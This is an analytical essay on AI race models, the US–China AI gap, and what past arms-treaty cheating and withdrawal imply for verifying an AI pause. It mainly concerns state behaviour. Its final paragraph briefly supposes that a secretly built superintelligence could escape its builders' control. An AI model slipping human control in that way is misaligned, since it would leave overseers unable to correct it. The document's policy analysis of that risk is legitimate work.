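An early model of an AI race suggests that rivals should not always learn as much about each other as they can. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models n teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability, which is a random number between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

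A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. When e is 0, a team doesn't care who wins, and when e is 1, a rival's victory is as bad as a disaster. When μ is high, skill matters much more than cutting corners.

Safety then depends on what the teams know:

- If no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, all choose the same safety level. Reducing it by a small amount ε raises a team's chance of winning by ε/μ, and each victory taken from a rival is worth se. But the team also adds ε to the risk in the 1/n of cases where it would have won anyway. The two effects balance at s = μ/(en).
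- If each team knows only its own capability, x, it chooses s = x/(en − e + 1). Weak teams take the most risk.
- If every team knows all the capabilities, the leader chooses s = Δ/e, where Δ is its lead over the runner-up. Leaders take the most risk when the race is close.

In each case, s stops at 1 if the formula gives more. The formulas yield these chances of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity (e) | Importance of skill (μ) | No team knows any capability | Each knows its own | Everyone knows all of them |
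|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

Lower enmity between teams makes the race safer. Adding teams usually makes it more dangerous, except when skill matters a lot and each team knows only its own capability. In that case, only weak teams take risks, and weak teams rarely win a race with many competitors.

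Ignorance is the safest condition throughout. In 2013 Armstrong and colleagues could say that real teams were close to it, since they knew their resources but not how hard AI would be to build. Today's labs test their models constantly, so that condition no longer applies. The useful comparison is between the last two columns, where the result is mixed. Openness makes the race safer in the bottom row, where enmity is lower and skill matters less.

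Emery-Xu and colleagues explain more of this variation by adding luck. In their model of two states, a better performance raises the chance of winning but doesn't guarantee it. With performance levels k₁ and k₂, the first state wins with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−m(k₁ − k₂))),

where e is now the mathematical constant (about 2.718) and m is the decisiveness of the race. A performance lead of 0.2 wins 55% of the time if m is 1 and 98% of the time if m is 20. *Racing to the Precipice* is the extreme case in which the better performer always wins.

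Decisive races are usually more dangerous, because cutting a few corners is more likely to win the race. When states reveal their capabilities, those that turn out to be far apart relax, since the laggard has little hope and the leader little to fear, but those that turn out to be level cut corners to get ahead. In the main example, where enmity is 0.9 and μ is 1.44, openness is safer until the decisiveness of the race, m, reaches about 6, at which point a lead of 0.2 wins 77% of the time. Above that, secrecy is safer.

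The case for secrecy is weaker than this suggests. If the better performer always wins, the formulas from *Racing to the Precipice* put the chance of disaster in the same example at just under 50% whether capabilities are public or private. More importantly, states in both models may be uncertain about a rival's capabilities, but they always know the range of possibilities and how likely each one is. Emery-Xu and colleagues use the missile gap as an example of the dangers of secrecy, but in that case the US Air Force had the odds wrong about Soviet missiles, and secrecy let the error persist. Accounting for such errors would strengthen the argument for openness.

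### Knowing a rival's position and seeing its compliance

These results are compatible with the earlier models, in which restraint lasts only if rivals can see what the others are doing, because the two groups of models concern different information. In the racing models, states have no agreement to keep and learn how capable their rivals are, while in the models of restraint they learn whether a rival has stopped. Emery-Xu and colleagues note that information plays a different role once agreements are possible, because each state can then make its behaviour depend on the other's. Fearon likewise says that cooperation theorists saw monitoring as necessary for threats such as tit-for-tat to work.

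If a government learns that its rival is level with it, it also learns how little progress a breakout would take. If it learns instead that the rival isn't training anything in its data centres, it has less reason to fear a breakout and no new reason to attempt one.

Inspectors can't always verify compliance without also learning how capable a party's models are. They could check a limit on training compute with chip counts and network taps while learning little about the resulting models' capability. To check a limit on capability itself, such as the loss thresholds OpenAI has proposed, they would have to measure what a nervous rival most wants to know. This is another reason to limit compute, although compute is still a poor guide to capability.

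Governments will also guess at what they can't see, and they may imagine something worse than the truth. Hiding capabilities makes most sense when two rivals are close and a small lead would be decisive. If one is far ahead, both are probably safer knowing it.

### How far behind China is

Late-2026 estimates of the gap range from about three to eight months. Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) puts the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. Epoch AI's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026) finds a gap about twice as large. The AI Futures Project estimates the American lead at four to eight months.

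These estimates cover different things. Raschka uses general benchmark scores, Epoch AI looks only at cybersecurity, and the AI Futures Project makes a judgment about two countries rather than measuring particular models. The differences matter for an agreement. If the length of tasks AI can complete doubles every four months, as METR found, the leader's AI can complete tasks 1.7 times as long as its rival's with a three-month lead and 3.4 times as long with a seven-month lead.

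All comparisons of released models also leave out the models that labs haven't released. If an American lab uses a model internally for three months before releasing it, a rival three months behind the public frontier is really six months behind. But Chinese labs may have unreleased models too, and outsiders can't test those. A government planning for the worst would assume that its rival is hiding substantial progress and would give little weight to its own hidden lead.

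The reaction to DeepSeek in January 2025 shows how badly people can misread even public evidence. A week after the Chinese company released R1, an open-weight reasoning model that scored close to OpenAI's o1, Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion in market value in one day. Much of the alarm came from a reported training cost of under $6 million. DeepSeek had published that figure a month earlier for the model it used to build R1, and had said it excluded the cost of earlier research and experiments. Some people took the release as proof that China had caught up, while Amodei argued that DeepSeek had roughly matched American models seven to ten months older, at a cost in line with the existing trend.

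The current dispute is over distillation, or training a model on a stronger model's outputs. In September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, of doing this on an "industrial scale", according to The Next Web. Reuters reported in November that one American official considered it the main reason the gap had narrowed, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one of several factors. Chinese officials reportedly defended it as a standard technique.

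How long a pause could last depends partly on whether the laggard relies on its own research or mostly learns from the leader. Gan's agreement ends much sooner when the laggard relies on its own research. Benchmark scores can't settle which the laggard is doing, because a copied model and an original one may score the same.

### Dialogues, joint tests and hotlines

Xiao, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S*, report that Tsinghua University and the Brookings Institution have held 14 rounds of unofficial dialogue since 2019 and produced three reports on terminology. In May 2026, Chinese and American leaders agreed to start an official dialogue. The work on terminology is useful because governments that define a training run differently will mistakenly accuse each other of violating an agreement.

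Talks can also change how likely a government thinks cheating is before an alarm sounds. With the inspections described above, an alarm is 67% likely to be real if the government previously saw a 20% chance of cheating, but only 30% likely if it saw a 5% chance. Friendly meetings alone shouldn't lower its estimate that far, because the experts who attend don't run the projects in question, and a cheating government would send friendly experts too.

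Xiao and colleagues also suggest joint discussions of evaluation and safety testing. If both sides agreed on how to test a model, they would argue less about what a score meant. Joint tests of their best unreleased models would be riskier, because two rivals who distrust each other might learn that they were equally advanced. Starting with released models would avoid that risk and still show whether both sides get the same results from the same tests.

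Hotlines address a narrower danger. Xiao and colleagues warn that as AI systems become more autonomous, a government may mistake a malfunction for a deliberate attack. The other government could call quickly to explain what happened, and could use the incident channel that Washington and Beijing agreed on in September. But a government that was cheating would also call with an innocent explanation, so the call helps most if it leads to something inspectors can check.

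A right to a second inspection would do this. If the parties punish only after two alarms, and the second check is as accurate as the first and independent of it, they would wrongly punish 1% of those who comply instead of 10%, and 77% of those punished would have cheated. They would still catch 64% of cheats, twice the 32% needed for deterrence with Gan's payoffs. Repeating the same test might repeat the same error, so the second check should use a different method, such as interviewing staff after a discrepancy in a chip count.

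The second check also has to finish while a response is still useful. In Gan's main example, the parties have 12 months to respond to a breakout at the start of the pause and 5.7 months two years later, which should leave time for a second check. If a secret project could succeed within a week, as Forethought fears for the 2030s, a government might have to act on the first alarm.

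## Cheating and withdrawal in past arms treaties

No rivals have yet signed an AI slowdown agreement, so the closest evidence of how one would fare comes from arms treaties. States that distrust each other have signed, broken and withdrawn from such treaties for more than a century.

### Secret violations

The table covers five well-documented cases. Its third column gives the year outsiders first had good evidence, often before they had proof.

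| Limit | Violation began | Outsiders had good evidence | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Versailles Treaty: no military aircraft, tanks or submarines for Germany | 1922 | 1926 | The Allies withdrew their inspectors, and Germany rearmed openly from 1935 |
| Biological Weapons Convention: no biological weapons | 1975 | 1980 | The Soviet programme grew, and Russia admitted to it in 1992 |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty: early-warning radars only on a country's edge, facing outward | About 1979 | 1983 | The Soviet Union agreed in 1989 to dismantle its radar |
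| Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty: no ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km | About 2008 | 2011 | The United States left in 2019, and Russia kept its missile |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty: no nuclear weapons for Iraq | 1982 | 1991 | Inspectors dismantled the programme after Iraq lost a war |

Germany did much of its forbidden work where Allied inspectors couldn't go. German shipyards designed submarines through a front company in the Netherlands, and the army trained pilots and tank crews at secret schools in the Soviet Union. This prepared the army to expand quickly beyond the Versailles treaty's limit of 100,000 men. The Manchester Guardian exposed part of the Soviet connection in December 1926. By then the Allies wanted better relations with Germany, and they withdrew their inspectors the next month. When Hitler announced an air force and conscription in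 1935, Britain responded within months by signing an agreement that let the German navy grow to 35% of the size of the British navy.

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 had no inspectors. The Soviet Union hid its weapons programme in a network of apparently civilian laboratories and factories that employed tens of thousands of people, and so gained a weapon that its main rival had given up. In 1979, anthrax spores leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat, and Western experts disagreed about whether to believe it. Western governments learned how large the programme was only in 1989, when a senior scientist defected to Britain. They raised it privately, partly to protect other talks with Mikhail Gorbachev, and never imposed a penalty. Ken Alibek, who helped run the programme and later moved to the United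 States, said he had been convinced that the Americans were cheating too.

The Soviet radar near Krasnoyarsk was much easier to find. It stood hundreds of kilometres inside the border, and an American satellite photographed it in 1983, years before it could have operated. The Soviet Union built it there to close a gap in its warning system, because legal sites in the far north would have cost more. American officials feared that the radar could help guide a nationwide missile defence, which the ABM Treaty banned. They said they would not sign a new treaty on strategic arms while the radar stood. This is the clearest case of detection and pressure working, although success took six years and a new Soviet leader.

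The INF Treaty allowed long-range tests of some missiles from a fixed launcher, and tests from a mobile launcher if the range was under 500 km. According to American intelligence, Russia tested its 9M729 missile both ways and so developed a mobile missile with a forbidden range. The missile gave Russia a cheap way to threaten targets across Europe and to match neighbours such as China, which the treaty didn't bind. The treaty's inspections had ended in 2001. The United States complained to Russia in 2013 and went public in 2014, but Russia deployed the missile anyway.

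Throughout Iraq's nuclear weapons programme, inspectors checked the nuclear material it had declared about every six months, while Iraqi scientists worked on enriching uranium in nearby buildings that the inspectors had no routine right to enter. After invading Kuwait in 1990, Iraq also began a crash programme to turn the inspected reactor fuel into a bomb, hoping to finish before anyone could stop it. The Gulf War interrupted the work. The International Atomic Energy Agency later adopted a protocol that gives inspectors wider access, but only in countries that accept it.

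In four of these five cases, outsiders had good evidence before the violator had gained most of what it wanted. Russia deployed its missile several years after the Americans became suspicious, and Germany unveiled its air force more than eight years after the newspaper report. Weak responses were therefore often a bigger problem than slow detection. The strategist Fred Iklé raised this problem in his 1961 article "After Detection—What?", which Downs and colleagues cite to argue that transparency matters mainly because of the reaction it provokes.

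### Open withdrawal

| Agreement | Who left | Notice | Reason | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty | Japan, 1934 | Two years | It wanted equality with Britain and the United States | Both built more ships |
| ABM Treaty | United States, 2001 | Six months | It wanted defences against missiles from states such as North Korea | Russia abandoned another treaty, START II |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | North Korea, 2003 | One day | It wanted nuclear weapons | UN sanctions after its first test in 2006 |
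| Iran nuclear deal | United States, 2018 | None | President Trump wanted tougher terms | Iran began exceeding the limits a year later |
| Landmine ban | Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland, 2025 | Six months | They feared Russia, which had never joined | Criticism, but no penalties |

The Washington treaty of 1922 allowed Japan three tons of battleships for every five that Britain or the United States had. The ratio spared all three a race that Japan would probably have lost, but Japanese officers resented it, and Japan cheated on the treaty before withdrawing from it. Downs and colleagues report that the Japanese cruiser *Atago* was 20% heavier than announced, and that American officials missed most of Japan's violations and, for domestic political reasons, did little about those they knew of. Downs and colleagues also count the giant battleship *Yamato* as a violation, but Japan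 began building it in 1937, after its withdrawal had taken effect. By 1940 the United States was building on a scale Japan couldn't match, so withdrawing left Japan with a worse ratio than the one it had rejected.

North Korea violated the Non-Proliferation Treaty before withdrawing from it. In 1992, within months of their first visits, inspectors found that its plutonium didn't match its declaration. North Korea announced its withdrawal in 1993 but suspended it one day before it took effect. In 1994 it agreed to freeze its plutonium program in return for fuel oil and the promise of two reactors. That deal collapsed after the United States accused it in 2002 of secretly enriching uranium. North Korea then revived its withdrawal, claiming that only one day of the original three-month notice remained. It now has an estimated 50 warheads.

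The landmine cases show that an exit clause can do little to restrain a state that fears for its survival. The landmine treaty doesn't let a member withdraw during a war. Ukraine, which was at war, declared in 2025 that it was suspending its obligations, though the treaty has no provision for suspension. The other five countries waited out their notice periods, and the last withdrawal took effect in February 2026.

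### A deal designed around breakout time

The 2015 Iran nuclear deal came closest to writing a response window into a treaty. Its negotiators worked from Iran's breakout time, the time Iran would need to produce enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb if it abandoned the limits. The deal raised this from two or three months to about a year by removing about two-thirds of Iran's installed centrifuges and nearly all its enriched uranium. Inspectors had daily access to the enrichment plants, so other governments expected to have most of that year to respond. They could restore UN sanctions without facing a veto, and attack if sanctions failed.

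The negotiators of the Iran nuclear deal had thought much less about an American defection than an Iranian one. The United States left in 2018, although inspectors had repeatedly found that Iran was complying. European governments set up a company to help their firms keep trading with Iran, but it completed only one transaction. Iran waited a year and then broke the deal's limits in steps. By the early 2020s, its breakout time was down to a week or two.

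In Gan's model, deterring a breakout takes one finding every 31 months if the response window is 12 months, and one every 18 days if the window is one week. Iran's scientists had also learned to build better centrifuges, and no new deal could undo that knowledge.

Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025, and UN sanctions returned that September. By November 2026, the United States and Iran had settled into a "frozen war of rival blockades" (Croucher, 2026, *Trump, Xi, and Putin's warless peace declaration*). According to a December headline from the Arms Control Association, Trump cast doubt on talks.

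An AI agreement could use the same method, though perhaps not the same numbers. The negotiators gained a year by reducing the stock of material needed for a breakout. A pause that lets both sides keep adding chips would shorten the time a breakout takes.

### How New START ended

New START was the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear forces. It capped each side at 1,550 deployed warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers, according to NTD's *US–Russia New START Treaty Expires, Ending Binding Limits on Strategic Nuclear Arms*. The treaty took effect in 2011 and allowed only one extension, of up to five years, so after 2021 both sides knew it would end on 5 February 2026.

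Under New START, verification broke down before the limits on weapons did. Inspections stopped during the pandemic in 2020 and never resumed. Russia suspended its participation in February 2023, during its war in Ukraine, and the next month stopped sharing information about its nuclear forces (Isachenkov, 2023, *Russia stops sharing missile test info with US, opens drills*). It said it would keep to the limits, though the State Department thought Russia might at times have slightly exceeded the warhead cap. Game theory predicts that cooperation will break down faster than this when both sides know when the agreement will end. But a few dozen more warheads add little to the strength of a country that has already deployed well over a thousand, so the case is a weak test of how states would behave near the end of an AI pause.

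In September 2025, Russia offered to observe New START's numerical limits for another year without verification (FAS, *The Aftermath*). Trump told a reporter that this sounded like a good idea, but the treaty expired before Washington replied (Liang, *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty*, 2026). On the day it expired, Trump called it badly negotiated and "grossly violated" (Bloomberg Government, *Nuclear Treaty’s End Jolts Arms Control Debate*, 2026). The two sides reportedly made a handshake agreement to do nothing drastic for six months (Lewis and Stein, *(Just Like) New START is Over*, 2026). The analyst Nikolai Sokov thought that keeping the limits informally would be largely symbolic without inspections, though it might make both sides slightly more predictable (quoted in SAN, *US-Russia treaty capping nuclear warheads lapses. What happens next?*).

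Each side could now expand its deployed arsenal without building new missiles. TWZ notes that American submarine missiles often carried fewer warheads than they could, and that the treaty had led the Navy to seal four of the 24 launch tubes on each of its missile submarines. An AI pause would similarly leave its parties with idle or restricted chips that they could start using again.

Washington wanted a replacement treaty that included China. *Washington should pursue trilateral arms control* (Kroenig and Marine, 2026) argues that two-party treaties no longer suffice because China is projected to have 1,500 warheads by 2035. On 19 November 2026, Trump, Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin met in Shenzhen and agreed to a dialogue on nuclear risks. Their statement contained no steps towards limits, according to Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026),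 and the dialogue had no timetable, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). Xi did leave a small opening by not repeating China's usual demand that the other two make deep cuts first. But as of December there were still no negotiations, according to Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026). FAS adds that budget cuts have reduced the capacity of the American agencies that would have to carry out a new treaty.

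### Inspections while they lasted

Several treaties worked for long periods. The SALT I agreement of 1972 froze the number of missile launchers, which each side could count by satellite. Both sides kept to its limits after it expired in 1977. SALT II never took legal effect, but both broadly observed it until the United States deliberately exceeded its limits in 1986.

The INF Treaty of 1987 went much further. The two countries destroyed 2,692 missiles in three years, and each stationed inspectors at the gates of one of the other's missile factories. The 1991 Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START) lasted its full 15 years and included regular inspections. Under New START, inspectors made more than 300 visits before 2020.

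Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention destroyed all their declared stockpiles, more than 72,000 tonnes, under international supervision. The United States finished last, in July 2023, 16 years after the original deadline. The convention did not eliminate undeclared weapons. Syria kept using chemical weapons against its own people although it had joined in 2013 and handed over 1,300 tonnes. The United States responded with missile strikes in 2017 and 2018, but the Syrian government stayed in power until rebels overthrew it in 2024. Any member can demand a surprise inspection of another, but none did so in the convention's first 28 years.

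It is hard to show that inspections made treaties last longer. The ABM Treaty lasted 30 years without them, and the Biological Weapons Convention has been in force without them for over 50. A treaty that nobody can check may even survive because nobody can prove a violation. Inspections do seem to have improved compliance. Russia began testing the missile that violated the INF Treaty only after that treaty's inspections had ended, and there is no sign of cheating on that scale under START or New START while inspectors were visiting.

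Inspections covered some of the most powerful weapons in existence, so they weren't limited to cases where the stakes were low. But each side kept thousands of other warheads, so it could survive being cheated. Good relations may also explain both the inspections and the compliance. Woolf (2026), in *Nuclear Norms in an Era of Renewed Nuclear Competition*, points out that the treaties of the 1970s did not limit warheads, and that the deep cuts came later, when relations had improved and both countries had decided they needed fewer weapons.

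### Why treaties ended

Six of the agreements above are no longer in force: the military limits in the Versailles Treaty, the Washington, ABM and INF treaties, the Iran deal and New START. Governments ended the first five openly, and New START expired. Secret cheating led to the end of the INF Treaty and made it easier for Germany to repudiate the Versailles limits, but it didn't end the ABM Treaty, the Biological Weapons Convention or the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

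This may be partly because states can't react to cheating they never discover. Still, it suggests that an AI agreement could fail even with excellent inspectors, because a government may decide it no longer wants the deal. In terms of the earlier models, R has fallen or T has risen since it signed.

Countries have often withdrawn from arms treaties because of threats from countries outside them. The United States left the ABM Treaty because of North Korean and Iranian missiles, and cited China's missiles as well as Russia's when it left the INF Treaty. It also objected to extending New START's limits mainly because of China, and the countries that left the landmine ban were worried about Russia. An AI agreement between Washington and Beijing would face the same pressure if a third country or an open-weight developer came close to the frontier.

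The United States ended three of the six agreements, each time under a president who had not signed the agreement. Krepon (2019), in *Disruption and Regression*, blamed Trump's withdrawals on vanity and a taste for disruption. That may understate the strategic reasons for withdrawing, particularly the Russian missile, but a rival deciding whether to trust an American commitment has to consider the next president as well as the current one.

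Punishment was rare and seldom reversed the violation. Of the five secret violators, only two had to give up what they had built, and one had just lost a war. Among the states that left openly, North Korea has faced the heaviest sanctions and still has its nuclear weapons. The most reliable penalty was that rivals abandoned the same limits. Sixteen days after leaving the INF Treaty, the United States tested a ground-launched cruise missile of a type the treaty had banned. The prospect of such a response resembles the threat behind grim trigger, and it did not deter Russia.

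### How much compliance can prove

Most states comply with most treaties, including many with no means of punishing violators. This doesn't make punishment unnecessary, as Downs and colleagues explain with an analogy. A school orchestra that cuts its rehearsals by 75% may make no more mistakes in concerts than one that hasn't, but only because it has switched to easier music. States likewise choose which treaties to sign, and rarely spend years negotiating one they expect somebody to break.

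In their view, the important factor is a treaty's depth, or how much it changes what states do. Suppose a shallow treaty is worth 1.3 a round to each side, cheating is worth 1.32 and an arms race is worth 1.0. A 6% chance of timely discovery is then enough to deter cheating. With Gan's payoffs for an AI pause, the chance has to be 32%. Inspectors with a 10% chance of discovering a violation would therefore deter all cheating under the shallow treaty but fail to deter it under the pause.

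The arms treaties fit this account fairly well. SALT I froze American land-based launchers when the United States was no longer building them. SALT II let the number of land-based missiles with multiple warheads rise by 40%, and total nuclear weapons by 50–70%, which was close to what both sides were planning. Congress ordered most of the American chemical weapons stockpile destroyed in 1985, 12 years before the chemical weapons convention took effect, which makes the convention's success look easier too. Downs and colleagues even doubt that the Montreal Protocol required much, since most of the emissions cuts came before ratification.

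The INF Treaty and START are the best counterexamples to the claim that deep arms cuts require formal penalties. Neither treaty had any, yet START alone cut delivery vehicles by about 30% and warheads by 40%. Downs and colleagues answer that these cuts look deep only by comparison with the plans of a Soviet state that was about to disappear. This is persuasive for START, signed five months before the Soviet Union dissolved, but less so for the INF Treaty, signed in 1987, when few people expected the collapse.

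Trade agreements offer a clearer comparison because their commitments deepened over time. Under the earlier world trade rules, a country accused of a violation could block the verdict, and members authorised retaliation only once. When governments agreed to much larger cuts in trade barriers in the 1990s, they also made retaliation nearly automatic.

A pause in frontier AI would demand more of its parties than almost any past arms treaty, because it would stop companies and governments from doing what they most want to do. If the signatories of the White House Accord keep their promises to hire auditors, that will be very weak evidence that they would also keep a pause.

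### What carries over to AI

Detection speed is the most obvious difference. In the five secret cases, good evidence took an average of five years to emerge. If hidden AI projects were discovered at random at the same average rate, the chance of discovery within Gan's 12-month window would be 18%, well short of the 32% needed. The real chance could be higher, because states may have cheated in these cases expecting slow detection, and better-monitored treaties may have deterred them. It could also be lower, because the list omits violations that nobody has found.

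Notice periods carry over better to AI agreements. A two-month notice period would give the slowest country in Gan's examples time to restart its research, provided that the departing country honours it. The departing country might not, as North Korea showed by giving one day's notice.

AI is harder to control than missiles because of its **civilian value**. Katzke and Futerman draw on work by the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, who ask whether outsiders can tell a technology's military uses from its civilian ones, and how deeply it is embedded in a country's economy and armed forces. If the uses look alike, inspectors have to see more. If the technology is deeply embedded, they will also see more secrets, which worsens the conflict between openness and security that Coe and Vaynman describe. Both factors make inspection difficult for general-purpose AI but easy for missiles.

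Katzke and Futerman think that superintelligence is closer to missiles, because a project to build it would stand out from ordinary AI work and no economy would yet depend on the result. They suggest keeping the chips that train the most advanced systems away from those that run military AI, so that inspectors can visit the first without seeing the second. This would help protect military secrets, but companies can use the same staff, chips and methods for their next commercial model as for a step towards superintelligence. The line between those two may be much less clear than the line between a power station and a bomb, and a state could exploit that by combining activities that are each legal on their own, as Russia did with the 9M729 missile.

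**Private developers** have few parallels in the nuclear treaties, which mostly limited weapons that governments owned. The Chemical Weapons Convention is a better guide. Its inspectors visit commercial chemical plants as well as military sites, and the chemical industry helped design the rules. That is encouraging for inspecting data centres, although AI companies want to build their next models much more than chemical companies wanted to make nerve gas. Firms can also help a government cheat, as German shipbuilders did by working from the Netherlands. Their employees can expose cheating too. Outsiders learned the scale of the Soviet biological weapons programme only from an insider.

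Cheating on an AI agreement also carries a **risk to the violator itself**. A state that secretly builds superintelligence might lose control of it, whereas one that secretly builds missiles doesn't expect to be hit by them. Biological weapons are the nearest precedent, since they can infect the people who make them. The Soviet leadership learned this from the 1979 anthrax leak at Sverdlovsk, but it moved production to a plant in Kazakhstan and continued for another decade.
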